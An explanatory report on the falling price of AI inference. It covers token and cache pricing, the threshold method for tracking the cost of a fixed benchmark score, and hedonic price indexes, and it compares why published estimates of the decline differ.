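# Falling AI inference prices and the cost of a fixed level of capability

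## What inference is and how it is priced

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce output. During training, a developer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The parameters then stay fixed, and each user request requires a new calculation with them. The developer pays to train a model once and can spread that expense over all later use, whereas inference costs money on every request. *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, discusses this contrast.

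Since 2020, the inference price of a given level of performance has fallen severalfold each year on most measures, while the price of the best performance available has often risen.

### From request to answer

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word. *Pricing*, Anthropic's price documentation for its Claude models, equates one token to roughly four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. It estimates that a typical web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper PDF is about 125,000.

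When a request arrives, software splits the text into tokens and the model processes them largely in parallel. The model then calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token, repeating this until the answer is complete. A 500-token answer normally takes about 500 runs, each of which needs the result of the one before. Generating output therefore ties up the hardware for longer than processing input, though the exact cost also depends on how many requests a chip can serve together and how much memory each one needs. Providers price input and output separately, and on the newest flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic, an output token costs five times as much as an input token.

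Many models now work through a problem in reasoning tokens before they begin the answer. These tokens became a commercial product in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out at the time, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, that customers could not see the reasoning tokens but paid for them as output. That is still OpenAI's practice. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, a request can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. In the guide's sample record, the user sends 75 tokens and pays for 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning, so the visible reply is at most 162 tokens. If a request hits its token limit while the model is still reasoning, the customer pays but gets no answer.

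### Reading a bill

Developers buy inference through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model. Providers publish API prices in dollars per million tokens, with separate rates for input, output and cached input. Cached input is text that the provider has recently processed and stored, so the model does not have to process it again.

Suppose that a company's internal assistant answers a question about the staff handbook. The handbook takes up 15,000 tokens, which an earlier request has already put in the cache, and the question with its supporting documents adds 5,000 new ones. The model writes 4,000 reasoning tokens and an answer of 500. At the standard rates for GPT-6.2 Astra in OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list of November 2026, the bill looks like this:

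| Kind of token | Number | Price per million | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 5,000 | $8.00 | $0.040 |
| Cached input | 15,000 | $0.40 | $0.006 |
| Reasoning | 4,000 | $40.00 | $0.160 |
| Visible answer | 500 | $40.00 | $0.020 |
| Total | 24,500 | | $0.226 |

About 70% of the charge pays for text the user never sees. Without the cache, the request would have cost 34 cents. Filling the cache costs slightly more than ordinary reading, at $10 per million tokens for a 30-minute copy, so the first request of the day would have cost 37 cents. The company pays three cents extra once, then saves more than eleven cents on each later request within the 30-minute window.

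Discounts on cached text have deepened quickly, but headline prices do not show this. OpenAI's *o1* page lists cached input at half the normal input rate. The fraction is a twentieth for GPT-6.2 Astra and a fortieth for Anthropic's flagship, at the prices listed on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a job over many steps, typically sends the growing record of its work back to the model at each step, so the cached rate can affect its cost more than the headline input rate does.

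Speed and prompt length also affect the rate. A million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra cost $20 at OpenAI's half-price rate and $120 in its fastest mode. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, a prompt of more than 272,000 tokens to that earlier model doubles the input rate and raises the output rate by 50% for the whole request.

A buyer who knows all these rates still cannot know the bill in advance. OpenAI warns customers that the length of the input does not predict the length of the output, and most reasoning models have an effort setting that changes how many tokens they write but not the price per token. Models also differ in how they divide text into tokens. Anthropic changed its method with Claude Opus 4.7, and the same passage may now produce up to 35% more tokens. At an unchanged list price, that passage would cost up to 35% more to process as input.

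A single price per model has to combine the input and output rates, and the result depends on how they are weighted. The economist Louis Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, assumes three input tokens for each output token, which puts GPT-6.2 Astra at $16. Appenzeller (2024), in *Welcome to LLMflation*, an early and much-cited post for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, takes the plain average of the two rates, which puts the same model at $24.

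### Models and benchmarks

The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. Other things equal, a model with more parameters needs more calculation for each token. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) traces the growth from Google's BERT, with 340 million parameters in 2018, through GPT-3, with 175 billion, to Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone with the hardware can download its parameters and run it. Several companies can therefore sell inference on the same open-weight model and undercut one another, whereas the developer of a closed model decides who may offer it.

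Researchers compare models' performance using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, was a standard benchmark for years. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it, GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023 and o1 reached 91.8% in late 2024, slightly above the estimated level of human experts. By then, strong models' scores were so similar that the test hardly distinguished them. The same is happening to SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software projects. The leading score in Kaliaperumal's series rose from 49% in October 2024 to 97% in July 2026. A frontier model is one with the best performance available at a given date. The label applies to different models within months, so a price for "frontier AI" refers to a different product each year.

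### Four quantities

The price per token is the listed price, such as $40 for a million output tokens. It is easy to look up, but it doesn't measure how many tokens a job takes or whether the result is good.

Cost per task is the total cost of attempting one piece of work, whether or not the attempt succeeds. A model with expensive tokens can cost less per task if it uses fewer of them. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 at two and a half times the promotional token price of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet the testing company Artificial Analysis, quoted in Willison (2026), found that the two cost about the same per coding task at their maximum effort settings. Astra also cost less than half as much per task as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had the same token prices and the same score. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch that buyers should look at the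 price of a completed task and that pricing tokens makes no sense, according to CloudZero, which sells software for tracking computing costs. Brockman had an interest in saying so because Astra's tokens were expensive, but the measurements support him on this comparison. The gap between token price and cost per task widens with agents, which the research firm Gartner (2026) estimates need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot.

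The fixed-capability price is the lowest price at which a buyer can get a given level of performance on a given date. Analysts usually choose a benchmark score and find the cheapest model that reaches it, and they may state the price per token or per task. The result can depend on which benchmark they choose. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026, its tokens cost a fifth as much as those of GPT-5.5, the company's flagship from eleven weeks earlier. Kaliaperumal compared the two on 23 benchmarks from OpenAI's own tables. Luna did better on 7 of the 10 that cover agentic and professional work, but on only 9 of the full 23. On a test of recall from very long documents, it scored 41.3%, compared with 81.5% for GPT-5.5. The price of GPT-5.5's performance had therefore probably dropped by about four fifths for a firm automating office routines, but Luna had not lowered it for a firm that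 searches long contracts.

Another measure is the cost of the best performance available, a level that rises over time. The buyer pays whatever it takes to get the top result. Reasoning models have made this cost more variable, because on many hard problems they do better when they use more tokens. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, described a tension between this and the rapid fall in the cost of any given level of performance. Costs may rise for a laboratory that always runs the newest model at full effort on its hardest problem, even as they fall sharply for a buyer who needs the same kind of summary every year.

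### Price, provider's cost and buyer's spending

These quantities all differ from the provider's own cost for chips, electricity, buildings and staff, which providers rarely publish per token. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that total includes training and research, and nobody can work out a cost per token without knowing their share. A price can fall because the model becomes cheaper to serve or because the provider accepts a thinner margin, and it can hold steady while costs drop. Gartner expects providers to keep part of their future savings.

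A buyer's total spending also depends on volume. If the price of a token falls tenfold and a firm uses twenty times as many, its bill doubles. List prices can also overstate what buyers pay. Zhu notes that large customers negotiate undisclosed discounts, and that if those discounts grew, the true average price would have fallen faster than the list price. Subscribers can also pay less than list price for the tokens they use. *Fable 5 Goes Paid* (Park, 2026) reports that Willison used $110.42 worth of tokens in one day on a plan that cost $100 a month.

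### List prices from 2020 to 2026

The table gives only input prices, at the standard rate. Most of the prices up to April 2025 come from Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). The later ones come from Kaliaperumal and the two companies' own price lists.

| Date | Model | Dollars per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | 60 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 30 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 10 |
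| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 5 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 15 |
| February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.10 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 2 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 10 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 |

The price fell 600-fold in under five years from GPT-3 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was also a much better model. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost ten cents, and 21 months later GPT-6 Luna cost the same. Even when the list price stays flat, the price of a fixed level of capability falls if the newer model is more capable. Providers also sometimes cut the price of a model already on sale. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* describes OpenAI's cut to the price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $1 to 20 cents in the summer of 2026.

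Prices at the top of the market have not fallen steadily. Appenzeller noted in 2024 that o1's output cost $60 per million tokens, the same as GPT-3's at launch. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic charged $40 for flagship output, only a third less. Du fitted an exponential decline to flagship prices and found that it explained about 3% of their variation. This is partly because Du defined a flagship as any model above $5 per million input tokens, which excludes models once they become cheap.

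### Converting between rates

Analysts express price declines as percentages, multiples or logarithms, over periods ranging from a quarter to several years. In *The plunging price of thought*, Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and David Roodman (2026) estimate that the cost of a given level of performance falls by 47% a quarter. Each quarter's decline applies to the cost that remains, so 53% of the original cost is left after one quarter and about 8% (0.53⁴) after four. That is a fall of about 92% in a year, or about 13-fold.

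Economists often work with the natural logarithm of the price, because changes in logs can be added across periods. Zhu's main index falls by 0.51 a year in logs. After a year, the price is *e* to the power −0.51, or 0.60, of its starting level. It has therefore fallen by 40%, not 51%, which is a factor of 1.67.

Comparing percentage price falls also requires knowing the period each one covers. Gartner forecasts that running a trillion-parameter model will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. A 90% fall over five years is about 37% a year, whereas Appenzeller's tenfold fall is 90% a year.

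If a price falls by a constant factor *f* each year, it takes ln(P0/P1) / ln(*f*) years to fall from P0 to P1. The last column below applies this formula to a task that costs $40 today and would be worth automating at $1.

| Fall per year | Factor *f* | Fall in logs | Time to halve | Time from $40 to $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.67 | 0.51 | 16 months | 7.2 years |
| 90% | 10 | 2.30 | 3.6 months | 1.6 years |
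| 92% | 13 | 2.56 | 3.2 months | 1.4 years |

The wait shrinks from seven years in the first row to about seventeen months in the last. Both rates come from work published in the autumn of 2026. Zhu's rate is for list prices per token since January 2025, while Emberson and Roodman's is for the cost of reaching set scores on five benchmarks since 2023.

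## Tracking the cheapest model that reaches a given score

Most estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper use the threshold method, which tracks the price of a fixed level of capability. An analyst chooses a benchmark score, finds the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fits a curve to the prices.

### The method on invented figures

Suppose six models come out over two years, and an analyst wants to know how fast the cost of scoring 70% on a science exam has fallen.

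| Date | New model | Score | Cost per question | Cheapest way to score 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | A | 72% | 40 cents | A, 40 cents |
| July 2024 | B | 64% | 3 cents | A, 40 cents |
| July 2024 | C | 84% | 60 cents | A, 40 cents |
| January 2025 | D | 74% | 10 cents | D, 10 cents |
| July 2025 | E | 83% | 6 cents | E, 6 cents |
| January 2026 | F | 71% | 2 cents | F, 2 cents |

Model B is cheap but doesn't reach the required score, and C reaches it at a higher cost than A, so neither affects the result. The analyst keeps the four models that set a new lowest cost for reaching the score (A, D, E and F) and fits the line ln(cost) = *a* − *bt*, where *t* is the time in years. Least squares gives *b* = 1.44, so the cost falls by a factor of *e*^1.44, or 4.2, each year. Using only the first and last prices would give a yearly factor of 4.5.

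If the analyst had required a score of 80%, only C and E would have qualified, and the cost would have fallen from 60 cents to 6 cents in one year. With the same exam and models, the annual rate of decline would have been a factor of 10 instead of 4.2.

### Early estimates per token

Appenzeller's November 2024 estimate that prices fall tenfold a year was based on two scores on MMLU. When GPT-3 became publicly available in November 2021, it was the only model that could score 42, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached the same score for $0.06 per million tokens, a thousandth of the price. For a score of 83, the price fell 62-fold in the 20 months after GPT-4 came out, or about 12-fold a year. Appenzeller considered only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and some of the scores came from tests that gave the model worked examples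 first.

*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2025) extended the method to six benchmarks, using the scores of well-known models as thresholds. For instance, it tracked the price of matching GPT-3 on MMLU and the price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. Across the thresholds, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year.

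The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year, based on a fitted trend line. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 Microsoft's small model Phi 4 scored higher for 12 cents. Those two prices imply a fall of about 27-fold a year. The fitted line is steeper because it starts at $53, above the real price, and ends at 8 cents, below it. The threshold was also low, since GPT-4 scored 33% on an exam where guessing among four options scores 25%.

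The 900-fold figure is for matching a later model, GPT-4o, on the same exam. The lowest price for doing so fell from $7.50 in May 2024 to $6.00 in June, $2.19 in September and 12 cents in December. Four prices over seven months are thin evidence for an annual rate, and Cottier and colleagues warned that the fastest falls were all recent and might not last. In their data, the price of reaching at least one older threshold was already falling more slowly. The price of matching GPT-3's MMLU score fell 300-fold in the two years to December 2023, to 20 cents, but only to 7 cents over the next ten months.

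### Pricing the whole test

Both of these studies compared prices per token, so they missed any change in the number of tokens that models used on the test.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore worked out what it cost to run an entire benchmark. They took the number of tokens each model used on the test and multiplied it by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. Their prices, from archived web pages, cover April 2024 to November 2025. Instead of choosing a single threshold, they fitted a regression to models with many different scores:

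ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ ln(*Y* / (1 − *Y*)) + β₂*t*

Here *Y* is the model's score as a proportion and *t* is time in years. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log cost for models with the same score. The expression in *Y* stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 90% to 99% counts for slightly more than going from 50% to 90%. This fits the experience that the last few points on a test usually take the most computation.

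The main sample contains only models on the cost-performance frontier, so it leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost. The table gives the factor by which cost fell each year. AIME here means mock versions of an American high-school mathematics competition.

| Benchmark | Frontier models | 90% interval | Data points | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 | 3.8 |
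| AIME | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32 | 13 | 1.6 |

A factor below 1 means that costs rose, so the figures for SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, are compatible with anything from a moderate increase to a 32-fold fall. The other two results are more certain. Models in general became cheaper more slowly than frontier models. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this to developers pursuing other goals, such as speed or skills that these benchmarks do not measure.

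These rates are much lower than most of those from the 2025 Epoch AI study. Gundlach and colleagues say this is because they counted tokens, left out the market's first years (when prices may have fallen unusually fast), and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Another of their choices raised their rates. When a price rose because a cheap provider had stopped offering an old model, they dropped that observation, arguing that it had nothing to do with efficiency. But a buyer who still depended on the old model would have paid the higher price.

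They also divided the models into bands by GPQA Diamond score and estimated a rate for each. Costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold in the lowest. The direction agrees with the Epoch AI tables, but the 31-fold figure may depend on very few models. In the discussion of *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, an online post on the same question, Gundlach said that the band above 70% contained only two points.

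### Searching across reasoning settings

The cost of using a reasoning model depends on its effort setting. In *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison*, a 2026 test on Willison's website, GPT-5.6 Luna answered one drawing prompt for 0.76 cents at low effort and 7.83 cents at maximum effort. On hard questions, more effort usually raises the score too, so each model has a curve of scores and costs. Testing each model at only one setting can therefore miss the cheapest way to reach a given score, which might be a strong model at low effort or a weak one at high effort.

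Emberson and Roodman's report for Epoch AI deals with this by comparing costs across models, reasoning settings and token limits. For each date in the past three years, they looked for the cheapest combination that reached a given score. Zhu counts 87 models on the cost frontier in the data they released. Their search is the most thorough application of the threshold method so far, and the closest to what a well-informed buyer could have achieved.

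The report used five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Costs fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, but the rate varied moderately between subjects. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report, gives falls of 39 to 43% a quarter on game puzzles such as chess (7- to 10-fold a year) and 50 to 52% in mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year). The mathematics figures lie within Gundlach and colleagues' interval for AIME, so the two studies disagree less than their headline numbers suggest.

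How fast the cost falls also depends on how long ago models first reached that score. The cost of a newly reached score falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to offer a level of performance can briefly charge a premium, which competitors and better technology then erode. The slowdown may also explain much of the gap between Gundlach and colleagues' highest and lowest bands, since the highest scores are usually the most recently reached.

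The cost of the $40 task would fall to $1, the point at which it is worth automating, in about a year if the task needs a level of performance that models have only just reached and the rate of decline slows evenly on a log scale from the first figure to the second. It would take about two years and five months if models reached that level two years ago and costs keep falling by 32% a quarter.

These averages also hide long periods when costs barely changed. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. TechSpot also notes that the report's own data begin in 2023 and that its figures for earlier years are extrapolations.

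### The GPQA example

Press coverage of the report has focused on one example. Roodman and Bye write that OpenAI released o3 on January 31, 2025, and that it could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for an average of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, which they calculate as a 725-fold fall in cost.

Either the name or the date of the first model is wrong. OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, on that day. Epoch AI's own table of frontier models dates o3 to April 16, 2025. If 30 cents is the cost for o3-mini, the elapsed time is right and the cost fell 80- to 100-fold a year. If it is the cost for o3, the same fall took about 15 months, and the annual rate is closer to 200-fold.

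On either reading, the example is far from the report's 13-fold average. It starts soon after models reached the score, when costs fall fastest, and ends with an exceptionally cheap product. The average comes from many scores on five benchmarks, so a mislabelled starting model in one example does little to weaken it.

### Coding tasks

Programming is one of the main commercial uses of AI, but none of Emberson and Roodman's benchmarks covers it, and Gundlach and colleagues had too few data points on SWE-bench Verified for a precise estimate. WeirdML partly fills this gap with 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. In each, a model writes code, receives feedback on how well the code works and revises it, with five attempts in all. In June 2023, GPT-4 cost about 60 cents a task. By mid-2025, the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B could match GPT-4's score for 0.14 cents a task, less than a four-hundredth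 as much.

Between 2023 and 2025, the cost of reaching a given WeirdML score between 5% and 55% halved about every two months, which is a 64-fold drop per year. The estimated halving time ranges from 1.7 to 2.4 months depending on whether the fit treats the costs or the dates as uncertain, so the annual drop ranges from roughly 150-fold to 33-fold. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, the corresponding range is 1.0 to 2.4 months, based on only about a year of data.

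WeirdML's prices date from the summer of 2025, but the calculation applies them to each model from the day it came out. Companies that sell closed models seldom change the price of an existing one, so this matters little for GPT-4. Providers of open-weight models compete, so the calculation can show a low price earlier than buyers could get it. Most of the open-weight models that affect the result came out in 2025, which limits the error to a few months.

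Even the slowest rate of decline among the three WeirdML fits is well above Emberson and Roodman's average. This may be partly because the WeirdML fits follow each score for at most two years after a model first reached it, so they mainly capture the early phase, when prices fall steeply. Staggered releases can exaggerate this early decline. If a developer launches an expensive model one day and a cheaper model from the same family the next, the calculation records a huge overnight fall, but it would record none if both launched together. Sampling prices once a month reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

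### Leaked questions and models tuned to the test

A fixed score represents a fixed capability only if the test measures the same thing in every model. Benchmark questions often circulate online and can end up in a later model's training data, which is called contamination. That model may then reach the threshold partly through memorization. In the invented table, suppose leaked questions had added three points to F's score. Without them, F would have scored 68% and missed the threshold. E would still be the cheapest model to reach it, at 6 cents, and the cost would have fallen less than 7-fold in two years instead of 20-fold.

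Contamination tends to make the decline look faster than it was. Appenzeller acknowledged that developers could contaminate MMLU results by accident or train for the test deliberately. Zhu checked nine widely used benchmarks for signs of contamination by testing whether newer models did better on each one than their other results would predict. Six of the nine showed a pattern consistent with contamination. Nobody has worked out how much of the decline in the threshold studies is due to contamination.

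Even a legitimate score can mislead when a cheap model is good at the test but worse at most other things. In the 2025 Epoch AI tables, GPT-4 scores 67% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 71%. By that test, the price of GPT-4's performance fell from $37.50 to $3.25 per million tokens in three months. But on MMLU, the same tables list GPT-4 at 86% and GPT-3.5 Turbo at 68%. Few people who used both models would have accepted GPT-3.5 Turbo as a substitute for GPT-4.

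Combining several tests makes it harder for a narrow model to qualify. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a 2026 post from a neuroscience software consultancy, applies the threshold method to an index that Artificial Analysis compiles from nine evaluations. About a third of the index comes from multi-step tasks. A level of performance that cost $1.22 per task in February 2026 cost 2.2 cents in August, a 56-fold fall. Rapid falls therefore also occur outside single exams that a developer might target. But the size of the fall still depends heavily on the level chosen. The same post puts the fall over the past year at about 30-fold for a given level of performance, which is less than the 56-fold fall at this level in six months.

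CatalystNeuro wanted a model to read about ten thousand scientific papers and decide whether each had reused data from a public archive. It estimates that one pass would have cost several thousand dollars at March prices and a little over a hundred at August prices, with models that had equal index scores. The estimate assumes that models with equal index scores are equally good at spotting reused data, which the index does not test.

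### Depending on the cheapest model

Because the threshold method uses only the lowest price, a single product can determine the result. In the 2025 Epoch AI study, 9 of the 21 trend lines, covering four of the six benchmarks, end with Phi 4. If Phi 4 was weaker than its scores suggested, or its provider sold it at a loss, all nine lines are too steep. Because they share an end point, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

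GPT-5.6 Luna plays a similar role in the GPQA example. That summer, OpenAI cut the model's output price from $6 per million tokens to $1.20, the figure in an August list from the cloud-cost company DoiT (2026). At the original price, $0.0004 would have bought at most 67 output tokens, even before paying for the question itself, so the example probably uses the reduced price. If so, the cut accounts for a factor of five in the 725. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that the model's successor, GPT-6 Luna, launched on September 22 at $0.50 per million output tokens, with better benchmark results.

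Chance can also affect which model is selected. Two models of equal ability will score slightly differently on the same exam, so when many cheap models cluster just below a threshold, one may pass it by luck and be selected. Epoch AI runs many of its tests 8 to 16 times per model, which reduces this risk for studies that use its scores. The risk is greater for studies that take single scores from developers' announcements.

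The cheapest qualifying model may also be unsuitable for reasons that benchmarks don't measure, such as slow responses or a provider that the buyer's legal department will not accept. Buyers also usually have to switch models to get the savings. Among closed models, Gundlach and colleagues found only one whose price changed after release, so a firm that stayed with its first model usually kept paying the same rate. To switch, a firm has to test the new model on its own work and often rewrite its instructions, and none of the threshold studies counts that expense. Zhu's hedonic index, which uses prices from across the whole market instead of only the cheapest models, falls much more slowly.

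## Quality-adjusted price indexes and why the estimates disagree

Economists usually want a price index for a whole market so they can convert spending into a measure of output. If spending on inference doubles in a year while its price halves, buyers have received four times as much inference. The threshold method does not measure the price across the whole market, because buyers spend across the full range of quality, often on models that are neither cheap nor new.

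A quality-adjusted price index has to hold quality constant. A matched-model index does this by comparing each product's price only with the same product's price a month earlier. A hedonic index uses regression to estimate how price depends on quality, then measures how much the price of a given quality has changed.

### Three models at the same price

Suppose a developer releases models A, B and C a year apart and keeps all three on sale at a constant $8 per million tokens. Each model is one point better than the last on some scale of capability. Elsewhere in the market, an extra point doubles a model's price at any one date.

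| Year | New model | Its capability | Average capability on sale | Matched-model index | Hedonic index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | B | 2 | 1.5 | 100 | 71 |
| 3 | C | 3 | 2 | 100 | 50 |

The matched-model index stays flat because no model's price changed. B is included only once it has an earlier price to compare with, so the improvement it brought is never counted. The log change in the hedonic index is the change in the average log price, here zero, minus the rise in average capability times 0.69, the amount each point adds to the log price. In year 2 average capability rises by half a point, so the index falls by 0.35 in logs, or 29%.

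For a buyer who always moves to the newest model, the price of a given capability halves every year, and the equivalent index would be 100, 50 and 25. The hedonic index falls more slowly because A and B are still listed at $8.

The price of a point has to come from models of different quality that are on sale at the same time. A, B and C all cost the same, so an estimate based on them alone would be zero.

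Zhu cites research on a similar case in microprocessors, where a matched-model index understated the fall in prices once manufacturers stopped cutting the prices of chips already on sale.

### An index of 500 models

Zhu collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from archived web pages, and built both kinds of index. The hedonic one needs a measure of quality, and no benchmark covers every model. Zhu therefore estimated a single capability number for each of 782 models from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, using the equation

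ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *a*(*θ* − *d*) + error

Here *s* is a model's score as a proportion, *θ* is its capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Ten benchmarks have scores for both older and newer models, which puts the generations on one scale.

About 500 models had both a capability estimate and usable prices. For these, the price equation is

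ln(price) = *α* + *βθ* + *δ*ₜ + error

The coefficient *β* is the increase in log price for one more unit of capability, and *δ*ₜ is a separate log-price level for each month. The change in *δ*ₜ from one month to the next is the price change at constant capability. Because *β* may change over time, Zhu fitted the equation to successive 13-month windows and chained together the last monthly change from each.

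From January 2025 to July 2026, the hedonic index fell 40% a year (0.51 in logs), with a 95% interval of 10% to 59% (0.11 to 0.89 in logs). The matched-model index fell only 7% (0.07 in logs). The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole hedonic decline came from better models, as in the example.

The decline also came in steps, with February and September 2025 together accounting for half of it. Models new to the data in February included o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Those new in September included GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, and nano alone accounts for 43% of that month's movement. Price changes on existing listings contributed almost nothing in either month. From January to July 2026 the index rose by 0.05 in logs, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28.

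With so few steps, the annual rate depends heavily on where the series starts and stops. Starting one month later, after the February step, gives 0.43. Adding August 2026 gives 0.73, the headline figure in the paper's first version. But Zhu had taken August's prices from live web pages instead of archived ones, and almost all of July's listings dropped out of the data. The median price change was zero for the 203 models with a price in both months. Zhu concluded that the August fall came from the change of source, and now ends the main series in July.

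### Same ranking, different rate

Every capability score is an estimate, so the estimated rate of price decline depends on how the analyst treats the uncertainty in those scores. Zhu's main method draws 20 plausible capability values for each model and averages the results. This approach weakens the measured link between capability and price, so it gives the slowest decline of the three methods below when the scale includes all ten linking benchmarks.

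In the last column, Zhu tests for contamination by rebuilding the scale without the six benchmarks that show signs of leaked questions. These six include MMLU and GPQA Diamond, and all of them are among the ten that link the scale together.

| Treatment of uncertain capability | Log fall per year, all ten benchmarks | Without the six suspect ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average over plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
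| Shrink uncertain estimates towards the average | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Treat best estimates as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

The old and new scales rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but the rate under the third method drops by more than half because a hedonic index depends on how far apart the models are, not just on their order. A model one standard deviation more capable than another typically cost 2.7 times as much when all ten benchmarks were used, and 1.6 times as much without the six. If an extra point in the three-model example raised the price by 60% instead of doubling it, the hedonic index would end at 62.5 instead of 50.

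The right-hand column is not a corrected rate, because models from different years differ in more than their exposure to leaked questions, and the six benchmarks may have held real information about capability. In every version, the hedonic index falls faster than the matched-model index, by a factor of at least 4.7 in the central estimates. How much faster is uncertain, and two of the three intervals in the right-hand column include zero decline.

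### No result per task

Zhu also tried to index the price of a completed task, by multiplying each model's token price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Three versions of this index, covering different months, give annual log changes of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48. The interval for each estimate includes zero, so the data do not establish whether the price rose or fell.

The token counts are the weak point of the series, because Artificial Analysis measured them only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. The series also covers only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Emberson and Roodman's data. It therefore cannot confirm or contradict the 13-fold annual fall they report.

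### Two faster indexes

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found a much steeper hedonic price decline of 71% a year, or 1.25 in logs, from February 2024 to October 2026. Their paper is mainly about how quickly models lose revenue to newer rivals. They used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model handles, which let them weight each model by its use. Their regression also controlled for a model's speed, how much text it can take in, whether it reasons and whether it is open-weight.

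Their matched-model index fell by 14% a year when every model counted equally, but rose by about 11% a year when models were weighted by tokens. Two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, had launched at promotional prices that later went up. On these data, the token-weighted index shows prices rising even though quality-adjusted prices fell.

André, Bétin and colleagues (2025), economists at the OECD, published an earlier index in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*. They reported that quality-adjusted prices had fallen by 80% on average in two years. Zhu dates the fall to the 22 months from March 2023 to January 2025, which makes it 0.88 a year in logs. The index combines text with other media, each with its own measure of quality, such as word error rate for transcription models and Elo ratings from head-to-head comparisons for image models.

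### The estimates on one scale

| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Log fall per year | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a score, per task | Since 2023 | 2.56 | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | GPQA Diamond run, frontier models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 1.67 | 5.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tokens, weighted by use | February 2024 to October 2026 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
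| André and colleagues | Several media | March 2023 to January 2025 | 0.88 | 2.4 |
| Zhu, hedonic | Tokens, unweighted | January 2025 to July 2026 | 0.51 (0.34 to 0.89 across methods) | 1.7 (1.4 to 2.4) |
| Zhu, matched-model | Tokens, unweighted | January 2025 to July 2026 | 0.07 | 1.07 |

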